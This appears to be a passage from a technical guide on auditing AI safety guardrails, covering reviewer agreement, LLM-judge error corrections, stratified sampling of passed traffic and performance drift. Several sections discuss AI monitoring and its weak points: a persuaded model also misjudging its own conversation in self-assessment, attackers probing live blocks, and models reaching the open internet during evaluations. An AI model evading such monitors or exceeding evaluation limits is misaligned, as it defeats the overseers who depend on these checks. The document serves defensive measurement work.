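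A small team can investigate disagreements with less work by giving reviewers their disputed items again a week later, mixed in with new ones. A reviewer who reverses a label probably made a slip the first time or found the case very close. If both reviewers repeat their labels, the team can ask which clause each applied and how they read it. If they read it differently, the clause needs clearer wording. If they read it the same way and still disagree, they probably differ in judgment.

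Careful experts can disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising. Even so, the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on ADHD.

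The lowest figure was for how well a response acknowledged the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Jafari and colleagues regard this as an irreducible conflict of values. I think the disagreement comes partly from an unclear policy. A rule on whether the reminder was compulsory would let both psychiatrists give the same label, even if one disagreed with it. More training might also have helped. Three people are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists.

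### Keeping disagreement or forcing one answer

A majority vote turns every disagreement into a single label and hides how close the vote was. In DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found conversations that the overall majority had called safe but that most demographic groups' own rules marked as unsafe. A guardrail trained only on the majority's labels would get no information that some groups object. Similarly, if one psychiatrist gives a 4 and another a 2, the average of 3 matches neither one's standard. Jafari and colleagues therefore want developers to keep the separate ratings and learn from them.

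On the other hand, a guardrail has to block or allow each item, and a release gate needs a count of errors. Keeping every label also keeps careless ones, which shouldn't be treated as minority views.

The team can do both by storing every reviewer's label and reason, correcting careless errors, and having the person responsible for the policy choose one official label for the gate. It should then report the disputed items separately, because they can change the result a lot. Suppose the guardrail is tested on the 1,000 items in the table above, and it blocks 38 of the 40 that both reviewers called unsafe, 20 of the 40 they disagreed on, and nothing else.

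| Ruling on the 40 disputed items | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All are violations | 58 / 80 = 73% | 0 / 920 = 0% |
| All are permitted | 38 / 40 = 95% | 20 / 960 = 2.1% |

The guardrail makes the same decisions in both rows. If the ruling determines whether it passes the gate, the team needs to settle the policy before trying to improve the guardrail.

### How LLM judges compare with people

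An LLM judge can label an entire test set in the time a person needs to label a few items. Several recent papers have compared judges with human reviewers. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two authors labeled 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then settled their differences. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two judges with three people on 80 samples.

| Source | Items | Agreement between people and judge | Kappa |
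|---|---|---|---|
| *RAG-Safety-Bench* | 100 | 95–96% | 0.90–0.92 |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 200 | 93% | about 0.86 (calculated) |
| *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | 185 | not given | 0.86 |
| *Chain of Risk* | 80 | not given for safe/unsafe | 0.71–0.74 |
| *IndicSafe* | 3,000 | not given | 0.64 |

The judges' tasks differed in difficulty, which probably explains much of the range. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the judge had a summary of the expected unsafe answer and only had to check whether the response matched it. *IndicSafe* used four labels, including "ambiguous". When it gave partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", kappa rose to 0.67. In *Chain of Risk*, people agreed with the judges at least as well as they agreed with one another, so a better judge might not have scored much higher.

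High agreement can also hide poor recall if the sample isn't representative. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* sampled 100 responses that the judge had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe, and found that the judge tended to under-report harm. Suppose a judge made 14 errors in such a sample, 4 of them false alarms and 10 missed violations. Agreement would be 93%. But if the judge called 92% of all responses safe, and 10% of those were violations, as in the sample, its recall would be about 45%.

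LLM judges do better on some subjects than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. The paper measured whether judges gave consistent verdicts but didn't compare those verdicts with correct labels, so its results show where judges are unreliable, but not how often they are wrong.

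Model judges are much cheaper than human reviewers. If two reviewers each spend five minutes on each of 1,000 items, at $35 an hour, the labels cost about $5,800. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared models with human reviewers on video moderation for advertisers. Every model cost far less than the human reviewers, and the cheapest labelled the test videos for $25 with an F1 of 0.88.

Adding more LLM judges is a poor substitute for human labels if the judges make the same mistakes. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on simulated office and administrative tasks and used four LLM judges to decide whether each agent had acted safely. Most pairs of judges agreed on more than 85% of episodes, but the main judge, GPT-5.4, matched individual human labels only 78% of the time. Some of that disagreement comes from human error, since paired reviewers agreed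 with each other on only 80% of episodes. If people and judges all erred independently, these figures would imply error rates of about 11% for a person and 14% for GPT-5.4, and two judges as accurate as GPT-5.4 would agree on about 76% of episodes. Most pairs agreed more often than that, which suggests that the judges share some errors, although the human comparison covered only 160 episodes. The risk of shared errors is why Anthropic's guidance warns against using judges closely related to the model being tested, as well as against a model judging itself.

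### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A judge's raw count can be badly wrong, but a team that knows the judge's error rates can correct it. Suppose a judge flags 8% of 100,000 exchanges. On items that people have labelled, it has 90% recall and 95% specificity, which is the share of permitted items that it correctly calls safe. If the true share of violations is θ, the judge's flags include 90% of the violations and 5% of everything else:

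0.08 = 0.90θ + 0.05(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85 ≈ 3.5%

The raw figure was more than twice the true one because about 3,530 violations produced 3,180 correct flags, while about 96,470 permitted exchanges produced 4,820 mistaken ones. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and gives a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and its flag rate.

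That uncertainty matters because violations are rare. If specificity were 94% instead of 95%, the estimate would fall to 2.4%, and at 96% it would rise to 4.7%. With human labels on 100 violating and 400 permitted items, Lee and colleagues' formula produces an interval of about 0.7% to 5.8%, even if the judge labels unlimited traffic. Their rule for dividing a labelling budget gives about eight permitted items for every violating one in this case.

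Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more general method. It takes the judge's average over a large set and subtracts the judge's average error on a random sample that people have also labelled. Suppose people label 500 of the exchanges and find 18 violations (3.6%), while the judge flags 41 of the same 500 (8.2%). The judge's rate is 4.6 percentage points too high on the sample, so subtracting 4.6 points from its 8.0% rate for all the traffic gives a corrected estimate of 3.4%. The method doesn't need recall or specificity, and it also works for scores and other averages.

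A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less informative:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all traffic − judge's rate on the human sample)

With λ = 0, the estimate ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it is the ordinary prediction-powered estimate. The best value here is about 0.39, which gives 3.6% + 0.39 × (8.0% − 8.2%), or about 3.5%. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that for large samples the ordinary prediction-powered estimate varies less than the Rogan–Gladen one, and that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method of this kind.

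Their formulas also show when a judge is worth using. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a true rate of 3.5%, 500 random human labels and a very large number of judge labels.

| Method | Judge with 90% recall, 95% specificity | Judge with 95% recall, 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.6 | ±1.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.3 | ±1.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.0 | ±0.9 |
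| PPI++ | ±1.3 | ±0.8 |

With the weaker judge, the two simpler corrections are less precise than ignoring the judge and averaging the 500 human labels. PPI++ uses the same 500 labels but is about as precise as averaging 750. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to do better than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

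The choice of method also depends on where the human labels come from. Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the same traffic, and the next section explains how to draw one. If the labels come from an existing test set with a higher share of violations, Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid while prediction-powered inference becomes biased. The correction is valid only if the judge has the same recall and specificity on the test set as on the traffic, which is doubtful when the test set consists of tidy hand-written prompts and the traffic consists of real conversations.

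A correction can even reverse a comparison between two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used LLM judges to mark two models' answers to exam questions. Recall plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, measures how informative a judge is. It was 0.85 in the example above, but for one judge on biology questions it was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Applying one shared correction to both models in biology produced a confident result in favour of the worse model. A team that changes the chat model behind its guardrail should therefore check the judge against new human labels before reusing an old correction.

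### How two papers checked their labels

In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of more than 208,000 prompts for a guardrail that attaches advice to risky requests instead of blocking them. They converted the labels of more than 55 public datasets into "harmful" or "harmless", had DeepSeek-R1 write explanations, and used GPT-4o-mini to remove items whose explanation didn't match the label. A computer science PhD student and an undergraduate then checked 128 items. One agreed with all 128 labels and the other with 127.

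If the 128 items were a random sample, finding no errors among them is good evidence against widespread mislabelling. It puts the share of labels that the first reviewer would reject below 2.3% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 4,800 such labels in the full dataset.

The check is much weaker evidence about difficult cases. About 41% of the training items come from general collections, such as school mathematics, trivia and coding problems, and few of their labels are open to dispute. A random sample of 128 would include about 52 of these items, but on average only 0.25 of the 384 toxic prompts taken from real chatbot users. The reviewers also saw each label, because they had to judge whether the explanation fitted it. Seeing the labels may have anchored their judgments, so their agreement doesn't show that two people working from the prompts alone would have chosen the same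 labels.

Jia and colleagues gave their reviewers a harder task. Four students with backgrounds in AI worked in two pairs and read 160 complete records of an agent's actions, covering 16 types of risk. They used written guidelines with examples and didn't see GPT-5.4's verdict. The two members of a pair agreed on 128 records (80%), and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict as they did on 109 of those (85.2%).

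These percentages are lower than the ones in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, but they are better evidence of whether the labels can be trusted, because people reached their verdicts independently. GPT-5.4 contradicted both reviewers on 19 records, which makes the benchmark's results uncertain. If all 19 errors went the same way, its unsafe rate on the records the reviewers agreed on would be about 15 percentage points too high or too low. The 85.2% also leaves out the 32 records the reviewers disagreed on, which were probably the hardest. A third reviewer could have settled those.

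The human labels also have weaknesses. Each student labelled about 80 records in two hours, which is about 90 seconds per record to read four turns of conversation with tool outputs. Some of the 20% disagreement may therefore be due to haste.

In a separate check, two reviewers rated the quality of 160 automatically generated scenarios. Their pass-or-fail decisions agreed on 147 of them (91.9%), compared with 80% for the agents' records. All 147 agreements were passes, because the reviewers gave only 13 failing verdicts between them, each on a scenario the other reviewer passed. Kappa is therefore zero or slightly negative, and the 91.9% is no evidence that the two could recognize the same bad scenarios.

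## Reviewing live traffic with people

After launch, a team can learn about over-blocks from users' appeals and from the items the guardrail blocked. Misses appear only in the passed traffic, which nobody reads unless the team samples it. An audit is a sample of live items that people label to estimate current error rates. A test before launch can't replace an audit. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic wrote that their effectiveness may shift as attackers and defenders adapt to each other, so it planned to keep assessing them.

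Over-blocks are fairly easy to measure. The example service has 9,950 a month, so if 2% of the wrongly blocked users appeal, it receives about 200 appeals. Appeals supply useful examples, but they come from users who are unusually persistent or know that they can appeal, so they don't show how often blocks are wrong. To estimate that, the service can label a random sample of blocked items. 400 labels are enough to estimate its precision of 31% to within about 4.5 percentage points.

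### Sampling the passed traffic

Misses are much harder to measure because they are rare. The guardrail in the example allows 985,550 exchanges a month, and 500 of them are misses. A random sample of 1,000 would contain half a miss on average and has a 60% chance of containing none. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same problem in searches for legal documents. He warns that people who check their own work have an incentive to draw a small sample, because finding no misses looks like perfect recall.

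A large enough random sample would solve the problem, but few services could afford to label one. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) aim to estimate the share of violations in passed content to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence. For the example service, that would take about 189,000 labels, or nearly 16,000 hours at five minutes each.

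It is more efficient to sample by score, since many misses fall just below the threshold. Suppose the 20,000 passed items with the highest scores contain 400 of the 500 misses. The team labels 2,000 of these and 2,000 of the rest:

| Passed traffic | Items | Labelled | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 20,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 400 |
| Everything else | 965,550 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

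Each miss found in the first group stands for ten, because the team labelled a tenth of the group. In general, if a group has N items and the team finds x misses among n labelled ones, then

estimated misses = N₁x₁/n₁ + N₂x₂/n₂

estimated recall = correct blocks / (correct blocks + estimated misses)

The sample of blocked items gives a figure of 4,500 correct blocks, so estimated recall is 4,500 / 4,900, or 92%. True recall is 90%. The estimate is too high because the sample found none of the 100 misses in the second group, which would happen 81% of the time.

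### How uncertain the estimate is

Finding no misses in 2,000 items shows, with 95% confidence, that the second group of 965,550 items contains fewer than about 1,450 misses (0.15%). With 1,450 misses, recall would be 4,500 / (4,500 + 400 + 1,450), so the audit shows that recall is at least about 71%. This limit treats the 400 misses in the first group as exact. Allowing for chance in both groups lowers it to about 66%.

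The usual formula for a margin of error hides this uncertainty. As *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) sets out, the variance of a stratified estimate (one that combines separately sampled groups) is the sum of the groups' own variances, each multiplied by the square of the group's share of the total. In terms of counts, with p = x/n, this is

variance of estimated misses = N₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + N₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

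When the second sample contains no misses, p₂ is zero and the second term disappears. The formula then gives a recall interval of 90% to 94%, as if the team had read all 965,550 items and found no misses.

Webber recommends a Bayesian method instead. For each group, it adds half a violation and half a non-violation to the sample counts, then simulates many totals that could plausibly have produced the sample. Each simulation gives a value for recall, and the middle 95% of these values form the interval. For the two groups here, the interval is about 74% to 93%. In Webber's tests, these intervals contained the true recall about as often as they should. The exact limit is safer for a release gate because it doesn't depend on a starting assumption about how rare misses are.

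Small samples also tend to make recall look too high on average. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 25%. If reviewers label 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the rest, the average estimate is 31%.

### Choosing what to label

The team can narrow the interval by moving labels to the group that causes most of the uncertainty. The best share for each group is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. In the example, that means about 890 of the 4,000 labels for the high-scoring group and 3,110 for the lower-scoring group. The estimate would then be about as precise as one from 12,400 random labels, compared with 9,400 for the even split. Adding labels also narrows the interval. If the team labelled 10,000 items in the lower-scoring group and found one miss, it could put recall at 84% or more.

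The best way to divide labels between the groups isn't known in advance, so Wei and colleagues first label a small pilot sample from each group and use the results to divide the remaining labels. They tested this on 1.7 million news comments with a simple keyword filter that was almost 95% accurate but caught only 33% of toxic comments. The best version of their method needed up to 50% fewer labels than random sampling. The reduction may differ for a guardrail, because 4.1% of the comments that passed their filter were toxic, about 80 times the share of misses among passed traffic in the example.

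Sorting traffic by a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as people supply the labels and every item has a known chance of selection. Using a different classifier's score is still worthwhile, because the guardrail gives low scores to the violations it is worst at detecting.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, takes this approach further. It draws a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by its risk score, then corrects the estimate by giving more weight to items that were less likely to be drawn. At the same labelling cost, the share of violations in these samples was 6 to 11 times that in samples based on views alone. In a simulation, making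 the risk score much less accurate widened the intervals by 63% but caused almost no bias. Relying too heavily on the score, by raising it to the fourth power, made the intervals 2.9 times as wide, because a few items that were unlikely to be drawn then received very large weights.

A single item can also have a large effect in the example service's audit. Each miss found in the second group adds about 483 to the estimated total, so finding one would lower estimated recall from 92% to 84%. A second reviewer should confirm any such item. When Pinterest's figures change suddenly, the team relabels the same items and sends the violations that affect the figures most to experts before accepting the change.

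Reviewers can't audit traffic that the service hasn't logged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so a sample of the logs couldn't have revealed the problem. A team can look for such gaps by comparing the number of logged exchanges with an independent count, such as its billing count.

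### Other ways to find misses

User reports cost little and sometimes reveal a problem before an audit does. They work best when the person who sees the content objects to it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with fraud and gets it won't report it, and the victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Even on Pinterest, where other people can see the content, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the measured prevalence of violations.

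After an incident, the team knows what to search for in older traffic. In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. A search like this can show how far a known problem extends, but it will not find other kinds of misses.

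Some misuse is visible only across many exchanges that each look harmless. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues have a model summarize individual interactions and then summarize the summaries, so that a reviewer can see a pattern without reading every transcript. They describe the method as early research.

A second detector can search all the passed traffic and help estimate how many violations the guardrail missed. Suppose it flags 3,600 of the 4,500 violations that the guardrail blocked, or 80%. Reviewers then check its flags in the passed traffic and confirm 400 misses. If the detector also catches 80% of the violations that the guardrail missed, the total number of misses is 400 / 0.8 = 500. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, marking some animals and counting how many of them appear in a second catch.

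The method assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently, which is unlikely when both have trouble with the same coded language. If the second detector caught only 40% of the guardrail's misses, reviewers would confirm 200 of them. The team would then estimate 250 misses instead of 500, and a recall of 95% instead of 90%.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

Since June 2026, Anthropic has used Claude as an additional detector. After each response, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. It gives its reason in one sentence. This takes little computing because the model has already processed the conversation.

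Zhang and colleagues reported that self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, at a 1% false positive rate. That classifier is also a language model, so the 78% measures agreement between two models. If the stronger classifier caught 80% of all misuse, self-assessment's true recall could be from 62% to 82%, depending on how much of the other 20% it caught. Human labels on a random sample of conversations that neither model flagged would help narrow this range.

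Live traffic provides better evidence, because self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse there that other methods had not identified. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, one business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment also led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. These cases show that the other detectors had missed a great deal, but not how much self-assessment itself misses.

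Even a 1% false positive rate would produce 9,950 mistaken flags a month on the example service's traffic. If self-assessment also caught 78% of the 5,000 violations, 28% of its flags would be correct. Anthropic therefore groups flags by organization every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to its safety team, according to 凤凰网. Such a rule has to account for each customer's volume, since at a 1% rate a customer with 1,000 harmless conversations a day would average ten mistaken flags a day.

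According to the same report, Anthropic doesn't use self-assessment to block conversations as they happen because blocking gives attackers feedback. In a test of live blocking, their success rate fell only from 79% to 54% because they could see what triggered a block and try something else. They don't get this feedback when the assessment is hidden from them.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment has the model check its own work. A prompt that persuades Claude to help with something harmful might also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. A separate classifier may understand less of the context, but the prompt hasn't already persuaded it to help. O'Shei expects companies to use both self-assessment and fixed controls that the model can't override. Combining them makes sense, but reviewers would still need to sample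 the conversations that both allowed.

### Oak National Academy's lesson planner

Oak National Academy, a public body in England that provides teaching materials, reviewed real use of Aila, its AI lesson planner for teachers of pupils aged 5 to 16. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (Clark, Benton and colleagues, 2025) explains that a separate moderation model labels each section of a lesson as safe, as needing guidance for the teacher, or as toxic. A toxic label blocks the lesson and ends the session. The moderation model is not given the teacher's request or Aila's instructions, so they cannot influence its labels, whereas Anthropic's self-assessment does include this kind of context.

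Before launch, Oak compared the model's verdicts with those of the experts who had written its existing lessons. After the launch in September 2024, teachers created 45,000 lessons, and Oak had Aila generate more than 1,000 others on representative topics without a teacher's input. Oak's technical and subject experts reviewed lessons from both sets and with all three labels. They included lessons labelled safe because any problems the model had missed would be there.

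The review found types of lesson that the earlier tests had not prepared Oak for. Some covered events after the language model's training data ended, such as the 2024 US election and recent conflicts. Others covered subjects that schools teach outside the national curriculum, such as outdoor skills and lessons for particular special educational needs. The generated lessons were a poor guide to such cases because Aila, with no teacher involved, produced the most school-appropriate version of each topic. A teacher could steer a lesson away from that version.

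The review also exposed a problem with the test procedure. When Oak ran the moderation model on finished lessons, the verdict often differed from the original one. For example, the model might block a lesson called "Weapons of mass destruction" because of its title, but the finished lesson, covering ethical and religious views for 15- and 16-year-olds, might need only guidance for the teacher. Oak now tests lessons section by section, as the live system does. Audits that rerun a guardrail on stored conversations should also test them piece by piece, since the guardrail may have made its decision before the rest of the conversation existed.

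Clark and colleagues report no miss rate or over-block rate. Their review is good evidence that experts can find new error types in live material, but other schools can't use it to estimate how often Aila's guardrail is wrong. Over-blocks are probably the more common error, because Oak deliberately made the moderation model oversensitive.

### How often to review, and who should do it

The cost of an audit limits how often a service can run one. For the example service, reviewing 4,000 passed items and 400 blocked ones takes one person about 367 hours. Having a second reviewer check everything the first calls a violation, and a tenth of the rest, adds about 49 hours. At $35 an hour, the audit costs about $14,500. At the prices assumed earlier, the guardrail's misses and over-blocks cost the service $29,950 a month, and a monthly audit would add almost half that amount. A quarterly audit would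 average about $4,900 a month.

The team can spread a quarterly audit over the quarter by labelling about 340 items a week. This samples every week's traffic, so reviewers may notice a new kind of miss within days. But one month's labels are too few to estimate recall well. If a month's sample of 667 low-scoring items contains no misses, the low-scoring traffic it was drawn from could still contain more than 4,000. The team can combine the months into one estimate only if the guardrail stayed the same throughout.

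Some events justify an extra audit, such as a new chat model behind the guardrail, a policy change, or an alarm from the monitoring system. The law may also set a minimum frequency. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation at least once a year, and every six months for the largest platforms. Wei and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define accuracy, which lets a company choose whichever measure looks best.

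Reviewers should report to someone other than the head of the team that built the guardrail, since every miss they find makes that team look worse. General reviewers can follow the labelling procedure used for the test set, with specialists for the clauses that need them. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how Pinterest measures the quality of moderation decisions against a reference set labelled by subject experts. An audit needs a similar check on its reviewers because their standards can change from one quarter to the next.

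### Reviewers who agree with the machine

People who know a machine's decision tend to accept it. In a 1999 experiment on simulated flight tasks, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people with an automated aid noticed fewer of the events it failed to report than people working without one. Reviewers auditing passed traffic are in a similar position, because the guardrail has already classified every item as harmless.

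Deference can inflate estimated recall by a large amount. If it makes reviewers overlook half of the 40 misses among the high-scoring items, the estimate rises from 92% to 96%. Nothing in the results would reveal the mistake, and the high agreement between the reviewers and the guardrail would look like a sign of quality.

As with the test set, the team should hide the guardrail's verdicts from reviewers and mix blocked items into the queue. The team can measure how much reviewers defer to the guardrail by showing them its verdict on a random half of the items and comparing the results. If reviewers find 24 violations when the verdict is hidden and 12 when it is visible, they are probably deferring to it. The explanations from self-assessment help the team decide which accounts to investigate, but reviewers shouldn't see them during an audit.

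A separate problem is that people overlook a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target overlooked 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewing text is a different task, but the effect may well be similar. In the example's low-scoring group, only about one item in 10,000 is a miss.

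The known items that test reviewers' work can also help correct the estimate. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 known violations and find 40 misses in the high-scoring group, that group probably contains about 50. The known violations have to be as subtle as real misses, or reviewers will appear more careful than they are.

### Privacy and harm to reviewers

Users may not expect a stranger to read their conversations, and some contracts forbid it. Meta's *Prevalence* explains how Facebook and Instagram estimate the share of views that go to violating content. The estimate excludes private conversations, so it doesn't measure violations there. This is a bigger problem for a chatbot service, because nearly all its traffic is private.

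Leaving some customers out of an audit can make recall look better than it is. Suppose reviewers can't read some customers' traffic, and that traffic contains 30% of the violations. If recall is 90% on the traffic they can read and 60% on the rest, the audit will report 90% when overall recall is 81%. The audit report should state what share of traffic was unavailable to reviewers.

Automated checks can cover part of this gap. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that in November Anthropic began a public beta of a system that flags misuse spread across many requests. It is for business customers whose conversations Anthropic doesn't retain, and the conversation data stays in the customer's own cloud. Someone at the customer's company could label a random sample of conversations there and send Anthropic only the counts, although the customer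 might not want to report misuse by its own employees.

For traffic that reviewers may read, the service can remove names and account details first, limit access, and delete the sample after a fixed period. It also needs a written rule for handling any threat to someone's life that a reviewer finds. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two conversations that Anthropic reported to the police within six weeks, and criticizes the company for not publishing its threshold for doing so. One of the users later told a newspaper that the threat had been a joke.

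Reading violent or abusive material can also harm reviewers. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In the example's audit, most of the risk comes from blocked items, because a reviewer will see 31 violations in 100 of them, compared with about two in 100 high-scoring passed items. Rotating reviewers between the two queues spreads the exposure, and blurring images and letting people skip certain subjects reduce it. At Pinterest, a language model labels most items, and trained professionals review a smaller number under what Dobi and colleagues call established wellness safeguards.

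### How much of the review a model can do

Pinterest makes a strong case for automating most of the review. Its language-model labels cost about 95% less than human ones, and the system can label more than a million items a day. On items that experts had labelled, its accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers'. Automated labelling makes daily measurement possible, whereas human review could provide a result only monthly or quarterly. It also means fewer people have to read disturbing material or other people's conversations.

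Even a very good judge raises many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose the example service uses an LLM judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate to label all 985,550 passed exchanges. The judge would correctly flag 450 misses and wrongly flag 985 harmless exchanges. Counting all 1,435 flags as misses would put the guardrail's estimated recall at 76%, when its true recall is 90%.

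The Rogan–Gladen correction can remove this bias, but only if the team knows the judge's false positive rate very precisely. If the rate were really 0.05%, the same 1,435 flags would imply about 1,050 misses. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 96,000 human labels on permitted items, which cancels most of the savings. Lee and colleagues found that a corrected judge has the greatest advantage over human labels alone when about half the items are positive, but only 0.05% are positive in the example's passed traffic.

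The judge's instructions can add another bias. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that marked answers as acceptable or not, and found that the mix of labels in its worked examples could inflate the reported accuracy but not lower it. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge still made mistakes on individual items, so the paper recommends checking the judge against human labels for each new kind of data.

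It is better to use the judge to find possible misses, which people then confirm. Reading all 1,435 flagged exchanges would take one reviewer about 120 hours and turn up 450 of the 500 misses. Proving that few others remain is harder, because the recall a team can demonstrate depends on how many unflagged exchanges people read. If they labelled 2,000 of these and found no misses, the team could claim only that recall was at least about 70%. If they labelled 20,000 and found one miss, it could claim at least 87%.

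## How a deployed guardrail's performance changes

Suppose the example service's audits measure recall at 90% in one quarter and 80% in the next. The guardrail may not have changed. Users may have started making new kinds of requests, the company may have rewritten its policy, or reviewers may have become stricter. Attackers may have found a way to evade the guardrail, or an engineer may have replaced the chat model behind it. These causes need different fixes, so the team has to tell them apart.

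### Three kinds of change in probability notation

Let x be an item, and let y be 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. P(x, y) is the probability that a random item from live traffic is x and has the label y. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of drift by the factor that changes:

- Inputs (covariate shift): P(x) changes but P(y | x) doesn't. Users send a different mix of items, but the correct verdict on any given item stays the same.
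- Prevalence (label shift): P(y) changes but P(x | y) doesn't. Violations become more or less common, but they look the same as before, and so do permitted items.
- The policy or its reading (concept shift): P(y | x) changes. The same item now has a different correct verdict.

A guardrail's recall is the share of harmful items it blocks, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Each rate is calculated within one class, so neither changes if only the prevalence of harmful items changes. Recall can change when attackers change the kinds of harmful items they send, and both rates can change when a software update alters which items the guardrail blocks.

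### New users and new topics

Suppose again that the guardrail blocks 20% of harmless questions that contain an alarming word and 0.1% of other harmless exchanges. While such questions make up 0.5% of permitted traffic, its false positive rate is 0.2%. If a nursing college signs up and the share of these questions rises to 2%, the false positive rate rises to 0.5%, the service's limit, even though the guardrail treats each question as before.

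How people use a chatbot changes over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analyses 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026 that ChatGPT users donated to researchers. The topics the participants raised and the personal data they disclosed both became more varied. A guardrail tested on their early conversations would have had to judge later ones unlike anything in the test.

How much this lowers accuracy depends on the task. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) used a text classifier to predict engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. When the researchers trained the classifier only once, it gradually got worse over 52 weeks. Retraining it every 13 weeks kept its performance much steadier. A guardrail may get worse more slowly, because a message that is a threat now will usually still be one later, while forum members' interests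 can change even when the questions don't.

A threshold's performance also depends on how closely current traffic resembles the traffic on which a team set it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, warns that a threshold chosen on curated harmless prompts may give a very different false positive rate on real users' prompts.

### Fewer violations and lower precision

Suppose violations at the example service fall from 0.5% to 0.25% of traffic and nothing else changes.

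| | Prevalence 0.5% | Prevalence 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations a month | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Correct blocks | 4,500 | 2,250 |
| Misses | 500 | 250 |
| Over-blocks | 9,950 | 9,975 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 31% | 18% |

By the formula for precision, the new figure is

(0.0025 × 0.90) / (0.0025 × 0.90 + 0.9975 × 0.01) ≈ 18%

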